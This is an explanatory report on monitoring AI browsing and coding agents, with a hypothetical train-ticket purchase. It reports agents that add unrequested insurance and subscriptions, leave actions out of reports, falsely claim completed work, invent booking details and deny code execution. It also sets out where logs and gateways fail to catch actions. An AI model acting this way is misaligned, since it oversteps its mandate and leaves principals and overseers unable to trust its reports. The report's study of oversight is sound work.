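# Monitoring AI agents' unseen actions on the web

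## What an AI browsing agent does and who can see it

An AI browsing agent is software in which a language model operates a web browser to carry out a task. It opens pages, clicks, fills in forms, posts messages and makes payments. Products on the market in late 2026 include OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude extension for the Chrome browser, Perplexity's Comet browser and Meta's Muse. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The agent provider is the company that builds or runs the agent, and a platform is a website or online service where the agent acts.

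A principal usually sees little of what the agent does. When the reviewer in TechRadar's *I tried Meta's new Muse AI agent* wanted a pair of shorts, the agent asked for a size and came back a couple of minutes later with a couple of options. That reply gives the result but hardly anything about how the agent reached it. It is also a self-report, which may be incomplete or wrong. The platform has its server records, the provider has whatever its software stored, and the bank has a record of the payment. An auditor, meaning an outsider who checks what an agent did, starts with none of these records.

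### The loop

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as working in a cycle. Given an instruction, the agent observes the current state of the page, reasons about the next step, selects an action, executes it and feeds the result into the next decision. The language model receives a description of the page and outputs a command. The software around the model, called the harness, prepares that description and carries out the command in the browser.

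The command is a "tool call", a short structured instruction, such as to click a certain element or type a certain text. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) explain in *FP-Agent* that the tools are wrappers around a browser automation library such as Playwright, or around the Chrome DevTools Protocol, an interface through which other programs can control the browser. After the harness executes the call, a menu opens, a new page loads or an error message appears, and the harness reads the page again. In tests by Wang and colleagues, seven agents completed mock flight bookings, shopping trips and forum replies, typically within three minutes.

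Harnesses differ in how they read a page. Many take screenshots. Kang and colleagues put OpenAI's Operator and the computer-use agents from Anthropic and Google in this group. The model receives an image of the page and responds with mouse and keyboard actions, so it may have to scroll to find a button further down. Browser Use, an open-source framework, instead parses the HTML, the code from which a browser builds the page, and repeatedly prompts a model for the next action. WebSurfer, a component of the AutoGen framework, uses the accessibility tree, a compact list of the buttons, text boxes, links and labels on a page. Some agents combine these methods.

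Whether an agent reads a page's code or works from screenshots affects what anyone can reconstruct afterwards. Kang and colleagues point out that an agent that reads code may act on text that is hidden or off-screen for a human visitor. A person who looks at the same page later may therefore find no reason for what the agent did. An agent that works from screenshots may click at a position on the screen, and if the harness stores the position but discards the image, nobody can later establish what was there.

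### Cloud agents and local agents

A cloud agent, such as Meta's Muse, uses a browser on the provider's computers. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) in Meta's cloud, with a built-in browser that the user can watch. Few people will watch for long, since the product's appeal is that they don't have to. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) advertises that longer tasks continue while the app is closed, and that the agent contacts the user when it has news or needs permission, for example before a purchase.

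The provider of a cloud agent has the best view of what it does, because every page the agent loads and every click it makes passes through a machine the provider runs. The principal sees only what the provider chooses to display. For Muse, Meta promises an audit trail of everything the agent has done and plans to do. Meta has also announced a later version in which only the user holds the encryption key, "so not even Meta can access it", which implies that Meta can technically access the contents of the current version.

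A local agent runs on the principal's own computer, as a browser extension or as part of a browser. The principal can watch the window and later look through the browsing history and the cookies, the small files that websites store in the browser. The provider sees less. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the provider receives the page contents that the harness sends, and perhaps little else. These products change fast. For example, OpenAI discontinued its Atlas browser on 9 August 2026 and moved its agent functions into the ChatGPT desktop app (HUMAN Security, *State of Agentic Traffic*, 2026).

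Local agents are harder for websites to detect than cloud agents, because their requests come from an ordinary home connection and many of their browsers report a generic name. Wang and colleagues conclude that a website cannot tell such agents from people by internet address and browser name. Cloud agents tend to connect from data centres, but they do not always identify themselves as agents. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026) describes a telecom carrier whose sites began to receive 19,000 to 32,000 requests a day from what looked like one operator's fleet of cloud browsers. The browsers signed in, passed the second login check, reviewed bills and put devices into shopping carts while identifying themselves as ordinary desktop browsers. Meta tells Muse's users that the agent's browsing "will appear as your activity" to the sites it visits, according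 to Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*.

### A train ticket for under 80 euros

Suppose a principal asks a cloud agent to buy a train ticket for under 80 euros. A banner covers the rail company's website, and the agent accepts all cookies to get rid of it. It picks a train at 69 euros, then ticks one box for travel insurance at 6.50 euros and another that adds the principal's email address to a mailing list. It pays 75.50 euros by card, which is within the limit. Its final message accurately gives the train, the seat and the total, but doesn't mention the cookies, the insurance or the mailing list.

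The table shows who can see what, assuming that the provider keeps an action log (a time-ordered record of what the agent did) and that the principal can open this log but normally reads only the final message.

| Step | Principal | Provider | Platform (rail company) | Card issuer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all cookies | Only in the log | Yes | Yes | No | Only with the provider's log or the platform's records |
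| Ticks the insurance box | In the log, or on an itemised receipt | Yes | Yes, as part of the order | No, only as part of the total | Only with the log, the receipt or the order record |
| Joins the mailing list | In the log, or when the first newsletter arrives | Yes | Yes | No | Only with the log or the subscriber list |
| Pays 75.50 euros | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes: merchant, amount and time | Only with a card statement, the log or the order record |
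| Sends the final message | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only if the principal or the provider shares it |

A "yes" for the rail company means that its systems recorded the event, not that the company knows software ticked the box. If the agent looks like an ordinary browser, the company probably does not know. It also never sees the instruction or the final message, so it cannot judge whether the principal wanted insurance. Of the parties in the table, only the provider has the instruction, the clicks and the final message, but the product under examination is its own.

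Payment services can also hold a record of an agent's purchases. Muse can pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, which generates a one-time card number to hide the real card details from the shop. Link then has a record too, but it covers only the payment and would not show the mailing list.

The first column would change somewhat for a local agent. The principal's own browser would store the cookies and list the pages the agent opened in its history, but neither the cookies nor the history would show the tick in the insurance box.

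### Three ways for an action to go unseen

Some actions are never recorded. If the harness keeps no log and the rail company stores the cookie choice only in a browser that the provider wipes after the session, nobody can look up the click on the banner later. Someone has to turn on recording before the next run to capture such clicks in future.

The insurance tick is more likely to be in a record that nobody reads. A principal who holds a valid ticket at an acceptable price has little reason to read through an audit trail, even a complete one. The remedy is to automate the reading, perhaps with an alert for any added charge or a second program that compares the log with the instruction.

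An action can also be recorded only by another party. Without the provider's log, the mailing-list subscription would be recorded only in the rail company's database. The principal would find out by asking the company or by receiving the newsletter. An auditor would have to obtain access to that database, which is at least as much a legal and commercial problem as a technical one.

The same click can fall under any of these headings, depending on who kept which record. A provider's statement that it logs everything, if true, therefore rules out the first case but not the second.

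### Hidden action

Economists have studied a general form of this problem, called "hidden action", for decades. They use "agent" for anyone who acts for someone else, called the principal. Employees, lawyers and contractors are all agents in this sense. The principal sees the outcome but not the agent's conduct, and because luck also affects the outcome, a good result does not prove good conduct.

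Bengt Holmström asked in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) when it helps the principal to have a further signal besides the outcome. Write *a* for the agent's conduct, *x* for the outcome and *y* for the extra signal, and let *f(x, y; a)* be the probability of seeing *x* and *y* together under conduct *a*. The signal is worthless if this can be split into two factors,

*f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a)*,

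so that conduct appears only in the factor that leaves *y* out. In words: once the principal knows the outcome, the signal carries no further information about what the agent did. In every other case a contract that takes the signal into account can do better than one that rests on the outcome alone. The signal may be noisy. It only has to be informative.

In the train example, the principal gets the same outcome, a valid ticket for under 80 euros, with or without the insurance. An itemised receipt is valuable because it shows whether the purchase included insurance. A total 6.50 euros above the advertised fare is a much weaker signal, since a seat reservation could also explain the difference, but it still has value.

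The theorem leaves out the cost of obtaining a signal, which can exceed the signal's value even when the signal is informative. It also concerns pay. Holmström's agent dislikes effort and responds to a contract, and software does neither in any obvious sense. The part about information therefore applies to AI agents more easily than the part about incentives. A principal can use an imperfect signal to cancel an order, withdraw a login or switch to another product. Switching also puts pressure on the provider, which is a company and responds to money.

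### How much agents do on the web

Headline figures about "bots" are a poor measure of browsing agents. Bots made 57.5% of web requests worldwide in June 2026, according to Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large part of the web (Shrivastava, 2026, *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance*). Much of that traffic comes from software that only fetches pages. In Cloudflare's own account, *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear call all the non-human traffic "agent traffic", but they also report that 52% of crawler requests were made to collect training data for AI models.

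HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, put browsing agents at only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic at the end of 2025, against 67.5% for training crawlers, according to TechRadar's *'AI-driven traffic is the fastest-growing category of internet traffic'*. The company's annual report gave a growth figure of 7,851% in a year for agents that click links and fill in forms, which Fortune (2026) and others have cited. Much of that increase is explained by the small base, but growth has continued. Search Engine Journal reported that agents made about eight times as many requests in October 2026 as in August on the sites HUMAN protects, and that Muse alone made 59% of them.

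Most of these requests fetch something to read. HUMAN Security found that 80% of agent requests in August went to product and search pages, 7.1% to account pages, 5.5% to sign-in pages and 2.1% to checkout and payment pages. By October, the product and search share had risen to 85%, while the checkout share was 1.9%, down from 2.4% in September. The number of checkout requests still roughly doubled between September and October, because total requests grew about 2.6-fold. HUMAN classifies requests by destination, so these figures don't show how many led to an order.

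Cequence, another security vendor, counts agent visits and looks at what the agent did in them. In a sample of 281,627 visits from mid-October, 85% consisted of reading pages or comparing products, and about one in seven went on to booking, buying, signing in or managing an account, Help Net Security reported. Among agents that Cequence had tracked since the spring, 13% of visits involved such an action in November, up from 1.4% in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets*. Part of that rise comes from a drop in read-only visits, which fell by 73% while action-taking visits grew by 240%. If read-only visits had held steady, the share would have risen to about 4.6%. Muse took some action on 51% of its visits in its first 30 days, far above the average. During early holiday sales from 5 to 15 November, 3% of agent visits ended in a purchase,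 compared with 0.2% normally.

All of these numbers come from companies that sell protection against bots, and they cover only those companies' customers. They also miss agents that pass for people and can include impostors. In one October week, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer agent, all of them part of an attack with stolen passwords. Help Net Security notes that this was about one and a half times the number of genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week.

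Retail statistics about AI can describe human shoppers rather than agents. Adobe reported that visitors from AI services were 72% more likely to buy than other visitors on Cyber Monday 2026, but etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) explains that Adobe counts people who follow a link from an AI service to a shop. Automated shopping agents still placed far fewer orders than human buyers. Similarly, only about 8% of shoppers have had an agent make a purchase for them, according to a Salesforce figure in KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*.

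## What agents leave out of their own reports

In the train example, the agent's final message was accurate about the ticket but left out the cookies, the insurance and the mailing list. Omission is one of four faults a self-report can have. An agent can also claim an action it never took, such as comparing fares on a second website, or deny one it did take, such as adding extras. Finally, it can overstate success, for example by reporting that it booked a ticket when the payment failed.

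An omission, unlike a false claim, gives the principal no sentence to check, so someone has to compare the agent's report with a record of its actions to find what is missing. Most researchers who have made this comparison studied coding agents, which write and run software for developers, partly because many developers have made their session logs public.

### Omitted actions

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of real developers' work with coding agents. The study compared the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls and its last message in each session. A language model split each last message into separate claims, then matching rules and a second model step linked those claims to actions in the log. On average, the last message referred to 9.4% of the logged actions.

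That figure overstates how much the reports leave out, because the method links each claim to one action at most. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, so a report of that length could cover no more than 7% of the log, even if "I updated the tests" stood for ten edits. The researchers also compared only the last message with the whole session's log, although earlier messages may have covered earlier work. In a second test, a model tried to reconstruct the log from the report alone and scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. This score also counts individual actions, so a short but correct list scores low.

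A more worrying finding is that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more the sequence of steps in its report resembled the plan instead of the actual work (a correlation of 0.55). A principal who had approved the plan would then read a report that seems to confirm that the agent followed it. When agents did follow their plans, their reports tracked the log. The measure is coarse, since it sorts all actions into six types and most reports contain few claims.

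Many omissions are harmless. *HANSEL* (2026) examined 96 runs of web agents built on Browser Use. The agents took an average of 12.26 steps per task, of which only 3.09 were needed to trace or verify the answer. Listing every scroll and dead end would make an agent's message worse. But a step can be irrelevant to the answer and still matter to the principal. For example, clicking "accept all cookies" doesn't help verify a train fare, but its effect outlasts the task.

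### A security problem that most reports passed over

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, tested whether agents report something that clearly matters. They gave each agent a simple data task and planted a file in its workspace with the same name as a standard Python module. When a program imported that module, Python could load the planted file instead. The file wrote a harmless marker to the disk and then passed control to the real module, so the task continued normally. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every file change.

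The planted code ran in 62 of 90 trials across 15 models. The agent's final report mentioned the security problem in only 13 of those 62. Some agents didn't report the problem because they hadn't noticed it, but in 46 of the 62 trials the agent wrote something during the run that showed awareness of a risk, and in 28 it explicitly identified the mechanism.

In three of the 13 reports that mentioned the problem, the agent denied that the code had run. The audit had recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions in those trials, the last of which used GLM-5.3. These denials could be honest mistakes, because an ordinary library can load the planted file without the agent asking for it by name, but they still mislead the reader. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, and all the trials used one minimal harness in a sandbox without a network connection. Checking the computer's final state would not always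 have helped, because in ten trials the agent had deleted or overwritten the marker by the end.

### Claimed work and overstated success

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review every file in a collection, then checked which files the agents had seen. A file counted as seen if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs with twelve models. In these incomplete reviews, agents explicitly claimed full coverage 52.8% of the time, did not disclose the gap 27.5% of the time and admitted it 19.6% of the time.

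The models differed in how they misled readers. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed full coverage in 10% of its incomplete reviews and failed to mention the gap in another 66%. Claude Opus 5 made false claims in 59% and never left the gap unmentioned without also making a false claim. Counting only false claims would make Grok look far more honest, although it misled readers more often overall (76% versus 59%).

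Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, against 32% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their readers knew that some files still needed checking. The researchers made the scenarios demanding because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore describe long, tedious reviews and are weak evidence about short tasks.

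Agents also write many inaccurate reports about ordinary work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from SWE-chat against the preceding conversation and tool records. They found that 37.24% of the reports contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that is false or goes beyond what the records support.

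The same researchers classified 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then conceded. Overstated success made up 69.3% of them, while misreported action history made up only 3.8%. In one case the agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on was for the older version. Resolving a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 more user turns and a median of 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The 3.8% is probably a poor guide to how often agents misreport actions, since users are less likely to complain about a misdescribed click than a broken feature.

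*Plans They Abandon* gives clear examples of agents claiming actions they had not taken. One agent reported "All tests pass" after only searching through the test files. Another announced a pull request, a formal proposal to merge code, that it had never created. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how common such claims are, using a model that judged 35.3% of claims unsupported. The model agreed poorly with a human reader, who was much stricter, so the researchers draw no conclusion from that number.

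*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer objected to or corrected what the agent had done, and found 16,118 such episodes. In 22.58% of them, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately. This is a share of visible disputes, not of all sessions or reports, and it leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the share of self-reporting problems among these disputes rose while disputes as a whole became rarer, but the increase was not statistically significant within code editors or command-line tools taken separately. Command-line agents had a higher share of these problems than agents in code editors (26.66% against 20.36%) and became more common over the period, which may account for some of the trend. Yang, He and colleagues drew their conceded claims from this study's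 episodes, and both studies use SWE-chat data, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two separate samples would give.

Reddit users have also complained about agents misreporting their work. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) analysed 163,487 posts and extracted 6,623 descriptions of agents failing the people who had delegated work to them. Misreporting appeared in 10.3% of these. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise. Reddit posts over-represent problems that annoy people enough to write about them, and the researchers do not treat the percentages as measures of how often these failures occur.

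In the same study, 73 experienced users rated written scenarios covering 23 kinds of failure. They tended to expect the more serious failures to be less noticeable (a correlation of −0.61), and they rated misreported actions as both serious and hard to notice. The study did not test whether participants would catch misreported actions in practice.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026) found that agents running newer coding models reported completion and named no shortcoming in 73% of the steps they passed, but also in 52% of the steps they failed. If half of all steps fail, such a report raises the probability that a step succeeded only from 50% to about 58%. Models differed widely in how often they gave such a report on failed steps, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 26% and Grok 4.7 at 82%.

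### Bookings, purchases and forms

The coding figures may not transfer to browsing agents. Web tasks tend to be shorter, so a brief message can cover more of what happened. Shops and airlines usually show a confirmation page, which gives an agent something definite to check. But while a developer can inspect the changed files and rerun the tests, a principal usually cannot recover a web page as the agent saw it. Mistakes on the web may also be harder to undo. Tang and colleagues found damage that was hard to reverse in only 11 of their 16,118 episodes, but a browsing agent can publish a post or buy a non-refundable ticket.

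In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which agents changed flights or processed returns through structured tools and a database showed what had really happened. Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks. Because most tasks succeeded, these false claims occurred in about one in ten of all airline and retail conversations.

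In the telecom tasks, only 3% of failures ended in a false claim. The simulated customer in these tasks could check the current state independently, which may have exposed errors before the conversation ended. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because customers could do this in only one of the three domains. If it holds, a principal who can check the airline account during the task is much better off than one who waits for the agent's message.

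An agent can also mislead the customer before it acts. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes an airline agent that offered a specific flight, with a time and price, without having searched for one. In another conversation, the customer agreed to a price difference of $69, but the agent charged $209. Invented details often appeared in neatly formatted summaries, which made them harder to spot.

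*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that could not open a booking site. The agent correctly concluded that it was in a test environment, invented reservation details and set out to add the flights to the user's calendar. An agent that reached the same conclusion during a real outage could leave its user with a calendar entry for a flight that nobody had booked.

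*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents that operate a browser by altering the responses they received. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a shopping return, received a forged success response and declared the task finished without checking the order status. Four of the six agents that read pages as text ended at least 99% of the altered runs with the command for "completed", and 54–85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 used the command in only about 65% of runs, but more than half of those runs had also failed.

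Ordinary websites seldom forge their responses, so those error rates are higher than everyday use would produce. But *StressWeb* (2026) found that web agents claimed more successes than they achieved even on undisturbed sites. On perturbed pages, claimed successes reached 5.3 times the actual number.

A more capable agent makes fewer false claims of success but may not report the tasks it fails. *CURA* (2026) compared two computer-use agents on 361 tasks. The stronger one, based on Qwen3.7-plus, was right 80.7% of the time when it claimed success, compared with 44.9% for the much smaller UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The weaker agent declared failure 142 times, while the stronger one never did, although it left 71 tasks unsolved.

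The nearest evidence on payments comes from *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), in which agents traded with and emailed one another. Of their false claims, 84.5% were about past actions, including 137 about payments. The agents could check payments but often made the false claim anyway. They were writing to other agents, so the figures may not carry over to messages written for a principal.

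None of these studies counted how often a browsing agent leaves a consent, a paid extra or a subscription out of its final message. An omission like the insurance in the train example is therefore plausible, but these studies don't show how common it is.

### Why reports go wrong

A summary has to leave things out, and an agent cannot always identify the details its principal cares about. During a long task, earlier material can also drop out of the model's input, and the model then writes its report from what remains. Tang and colleagues attributed 4.3% of all their episodes to lost context. For inaccurate self-reports, they could not determine the cause in 48% of cases. In the overclaiming study, Smyth and colleagues chose collections that fit into every model's context window, so lack of space does not explain the unread files.

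Agents can also give false reports innocently because they misread feedback. *RUIBench* (2026) tested agents that control robots, and 82.1% of failed attempts with Claude Code and 70.9% with Codex ended in a claim of completion. A fresh model, given only the final camera images that the agent had already received, recognised most of these claims as false, so in most cases the agent had the evidence but failed to use it. A browsing agent makes the same kind of mistake when it overlooks a red error message beneath a form.

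The harness can also be at fault, as *WebFovea* (2026) found for many failures of a screenshot-based web agent. But the harness did not cause all of that agent's errors. An early version answered from memory after a CAPTCHA blocked it, and in another task the model made up a whole series of steps in a single reply.

Training may encourage such behaviour. If a grader rewards a convincing final message without checking the work, a model that admits a gap can earn less reward. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that its o3 model made false claims because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled readers in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

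Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training caused the overclaiming they measured. As an alternative, they suggest that the training tasks may have been easy enough that models always did the work they reported, and so never had to learn the difference between finishing a task and reporting it finished. Under either explanation, models could overclaim without intending to deceive.

The remedy for false reports depends on their cause. Better feedback should help an agent that misreads a page, but the gains in *RUIBench* were modest. Telling agents which actions had failed reduced the share of failed attempts that ended in a completion claim from 87.5% to 81.2%, and automatic retries reduced it to 75.0%. More reasoning does not guarantee accurate reports either. In Advani's data, Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate of false success, at 79% of its failures, and its written reasoning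 tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

### Checking a report with another program

A principal could ask a second language model to read the transcript and judge whether the task succeeded. Advani tried this with five models, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models tended to judge a task successful when the transcript ended with confident language. A simple classifier based on word frequencies did much better. When each method could flag 10% of conversations for human review, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best language model caught 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms.

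Yang, He and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in an agent's report with the tool records. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers gave the same model the less specific instruction to look for unfaithful claims, it found only 60%. They tested the detector on coding reports, so its accuracy on web tasks is unknown.

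Such a detector starts from the claims in the agent's report and needs a record of the agent's actions to check them against. It would not flag the message about the train ticket, because every statement in that message is true.

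## Recording an agent's actions from the principal's side

A principal who wants to find out about the insurance and the mailing list needs a record that does not depend on the agent's final message. Software can record the agent's actions in four places: the harness, the browser, the gateway through which network requests leave the machine, and the operating system. A click can leave traces in all four, but each recorder receives different information about it.

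A principal with a local agent can, in principle, record in all four places, but one with a cloud agent depends on the provider for all of them. An employer's network gateway would carry only the principal's conversation with the provider, not the cloud agent's requests to the rail company.

We can compare the records using the last step of the train purchase. The agent has ticked the boxes for insurance and the mailing list, and now clicks a button labelled "Submit" to place the order. The log lines below are invented but contain the kind of information real recorders store.

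### The harness

The harness handles every tool call and its result, so it is the obvious place to log an agent's actions. Some harnesses offer hooks, points at which they run an outside program and pass it a description of the current event. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* explains how the company, which sells search and security software, used hooks to log the actions of the coding agent Cursor. Cursor runs Elastic's 280-line script whenever the agent reads or edits a file, runs a command or calls an outside tool. In about two months, the script logged over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines, or roughly 200 per machine per day.

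For the click on "Submit", a harness log might contain this line:

```
14:03:22  session=7f3b  tool=click  target=e41  result=ok
```

The harness assigned the label `e41` to the button when it last described the page to the model. A harness that works from screenshots would store a position instead, such as (642, 518). The result "ok" means the browser carried out the click, not that the rail company accepted the order.

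A harness log separates the agent's actions from the user's. Elastic points out that security software on a laptop usually cannot do this, because the agent's commands run under the developer's account in programs that the developer started. The log also gave Elastic an inventory of the outside services its agents used, which the company had previously listed from what people remembered to mention. Staff had connected the agents to more than 300 tool servers, 86% of which had only one or two users.

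Hooks capture only the events that the harness's maker exposes. Elastic's log contains tool calls but not prompts or the model's reasoning. Hooks that the company distributes through its Cursor business account also miss anyone who signs in with a personal account.

A recorder can also fail without any visible sign. Cursor reads its hook settings only at startup, so Elastic's deployment tools reported success everywhere while the log stayed empty until people restarted Cursor. A simple precaution is to have the agent perform a known action on each machine and check that it appears in the log.

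### The browser

A browser recorder can be an extension, a script inside the page or a separate program that connects through the Chrome DevTools Protocol. It can collect page loads, clicks and typed text, and the protocol also gives access to the contents of network requests before the browser encrypts them. The click could produce this record:

```
14:03:22.41  click   button "Submit"  https://rail.example/checkout
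             form    email=anna@example.com  insurance=on  newsletter=on
14:03:23.07  loaded  https://rail.example/confirmation
```

This record is the most informative of the four because it shows which button the agent clicked, on which page, and what it chose in the form. Steel, which hosts browsers for agents, displays the type, time and target of each event on a timeline beside a view of the session. A developer can find, for example, that an agent clicked "Express Checkout" instead of "Standard Checkout" 47 seconds into a failed purchase.

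A screenshot shows the page at one moment, and usually only the visible part. If the insurance box had scrolled out of view, the screenshot would not include it. Session replay preserves more by storing the structure of the page and each later change to it. A viewer program rebuilds the page from this data so that a person can watch the session like a video. BrowserOS, which makes a browser for AI agents, offers both methods in its neo product. Most steps have a screenshot, and clicking a step moves the replay to that moment.

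BrowserOS's replays also omit cursor movements and the contents of canvas elements, which are areas that a page's code draws as an image. If the rail company drew its seat map this way, the replay would not show which seats were available when the agent chose one.

A browser recorder, even a perfect one, also misses anything the agent does outside the browser. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may use a connected app instead of the browser when the app can complete the task directly.

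### The network gateway

A gateway, or proxy, is a program or machine that passes on network requests and can block them. In May, OpenAI (2026) published rules that it applies to its coding agent Codex inside the company. The gateway lets requests to expected domains through, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Codex can log each decision to allow or deny a request. The entry for "Submit" might be:

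```
14:03:22.46  ALLOW  rail.example:443  sent=2.3kB  received=14kB
```

Because the browser encrypts the connection, an ordinary gateway can read the name of the site and the amount of data, but not the address of the page or the contents of the form. A company can install its own certificate on employees' machines so that the gateway can decrypt the traffic. The log entry could then include the whole form, but the gateway would also handle every password employees send through it.

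A gateway can catch requests from any program on the machine, including a script that the agent wrote to avoid the browser. But it misses clicks that send no request. Ticking the two boxes may send none, so a gateway that does not decrypt traffic would have no record of either choice. A gateway also receives the requests that pages make automatically for advertising and statistics, and it cannot easily distinguish an agent's requests from those of a person using the same browser.

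### The operating system

The operating system can log which programs start, which files they change and which network connections they open. Its record of the click could be as thin as this:

```
14:03:22  process=chrome  user=anna  connection=203.0.113.20:443
```

The click may not add even that line, because browsers often reuse a connection they opened when they loaded the page.

Recording at the operating-system level is more useful for actions outside the browser, such as saving the ticket as a file, deleting another file or starting a second program. The module-shadowing experiment in the previous section relied on a file monitor of this kind. A screen recorder can also run at this level and capture every program, but a person or another model still has to interpret the video.

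OpenAI observes that conventional security logs mostly record what happened, so staff must work out why the agent did it or what the user intended. The company therefore has an AI system check the Codex logs when security software on a laptop reports something unusual. The system looks up the user's request, the tool calls, the approvals and any network decisions, then passes its analysis to the security team. This search is much easier if both sets of logs share a session number, or at least have accurate timestamps.

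### The page behind a click

A logged tool call such as `click e41` doesn't show whether the agent ran a search, filed a complaint or ordered a non-refundable ticket. The button's text may not show this either, since all three buttons can be labeled "Submit". Many harnesses also assign new identifiers to the elements each time they read the page. Screen coordinates are even less informative. If a banner loads late and pushes the buttons down, an agent that aims at "Reject" may hit "Accept all", while the log shows the position it intended to click.

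The parts of the page that the agent never touches also matter. Suppose the rail company had ticked the insurance box in advance. Clicking "Submit" would buy the insurance, but even a complete list of the agent's tool calls would not show this. To capture the purchase, the recorder has to store the state of the form at the moment of the click. It should also store the page that follows, because only that page shows whether the company accepted the order.

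Network requests can also be misleading because one that looks like reading may change something. Browsers normally use GET requests to fetch pages and POST requests to send forms, and the HTTP standard defines GET as "safe", meaning that the sender is not asking for a change. But websites can be programmed to ignore this convention, and links that unsubscribe a reader, confirm an email address or add an item to a basket often work through GET. A gateway that treats GET as reading and checks only POST would miss these actions. If the rail company sends an email to confirm the mailing-list subscription, an agent that opens the link in it may complete the subscription with a request that such a gateway classes as reading.

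A GET request can also send information out, since its URL may include a search term or an email address. Many sites use POST for harmless searches, so a rule that flags every POST produces false alarms. Domain-based rules, like those OpenAI described, do not distinguish reading from buying on an allowed domain.

OpenAI can allow a list of command-line commands that it knows are read-only, such as those that display a proposed code change. A gateway has no comparable list for websites. OpenAI also restricts Codex's web searches to a cache of pages that OpenAI maintains. A request answered from the cache doesn't reach the live site, so it can't change anything there, but an agent can't use a cache to make a booking that requires it to sign in.

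### The fields of a useful entry

An entry that someone can interpret months later needs information from several of these places. For the click on "Submit", it could contain the following:

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:03:22 UTC | Matching the entry with bank, website and gateway records |
| Session | 7f3b | Grouping the steps of one task |
| Agent | Product, version and model | Separating the agent from its user and from other agents |
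| Principal | Anna's private account | Establishing whom the agent acted for |
| Page | Address and a copy of the page before the click | Establishing what was on offer and at what price |
| Element | "Submit" button of the order form | Identifying what the agent clicked |
| Data entered | Insurance: yes; mailing list: yes; email: Anna's own | Finding choices that the final message omits |
| Result | Confirmation page, order number, total of 75.50 euros | Checking whether the site accepted the order |
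| Approval | Anna, in the chat at 14:02, for a payment of 75.50 euros | Establishing what the principal agreed to |

GitHub, a code-hosting platform, already marks agent activity in the audit logs it offers to business customers. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes four fields. `action` records what the agent did, for example `pull_request.create`, and `actor_is_agent` is always "true" for these events. `agent_session_id` links the event to a session, and `user` names the person who initiated it. Administrators can filter the log for the agent Copilot and look back over 180 days.

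GitHub records the agent and the user in separate fields, so it doesn't attribute Copilot's actions to the person who started it. These fields put into practice two of the ten principles for managing agents in the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), traceable identity and auditability. But an agent that operates a browser under a developer's login would probably appear in GitHub's log as the developer, because GitHub would receive an ordinary browser session.

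GitHub can log the creation of a pull request instead of a click on a green button because it runs the platform and knows what the button does. A rail company could similarly log "insurance added to order". Its customers rarely have access to such a log, so their own recorder has to infer from the page what each click did.

The approval field needs more detail than yes or no. According to *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex logs whether an approval came from the user or from a rule in the configuration. If the log is complete, a company can use this field to show that a matching rule or a person approved every command that ran.

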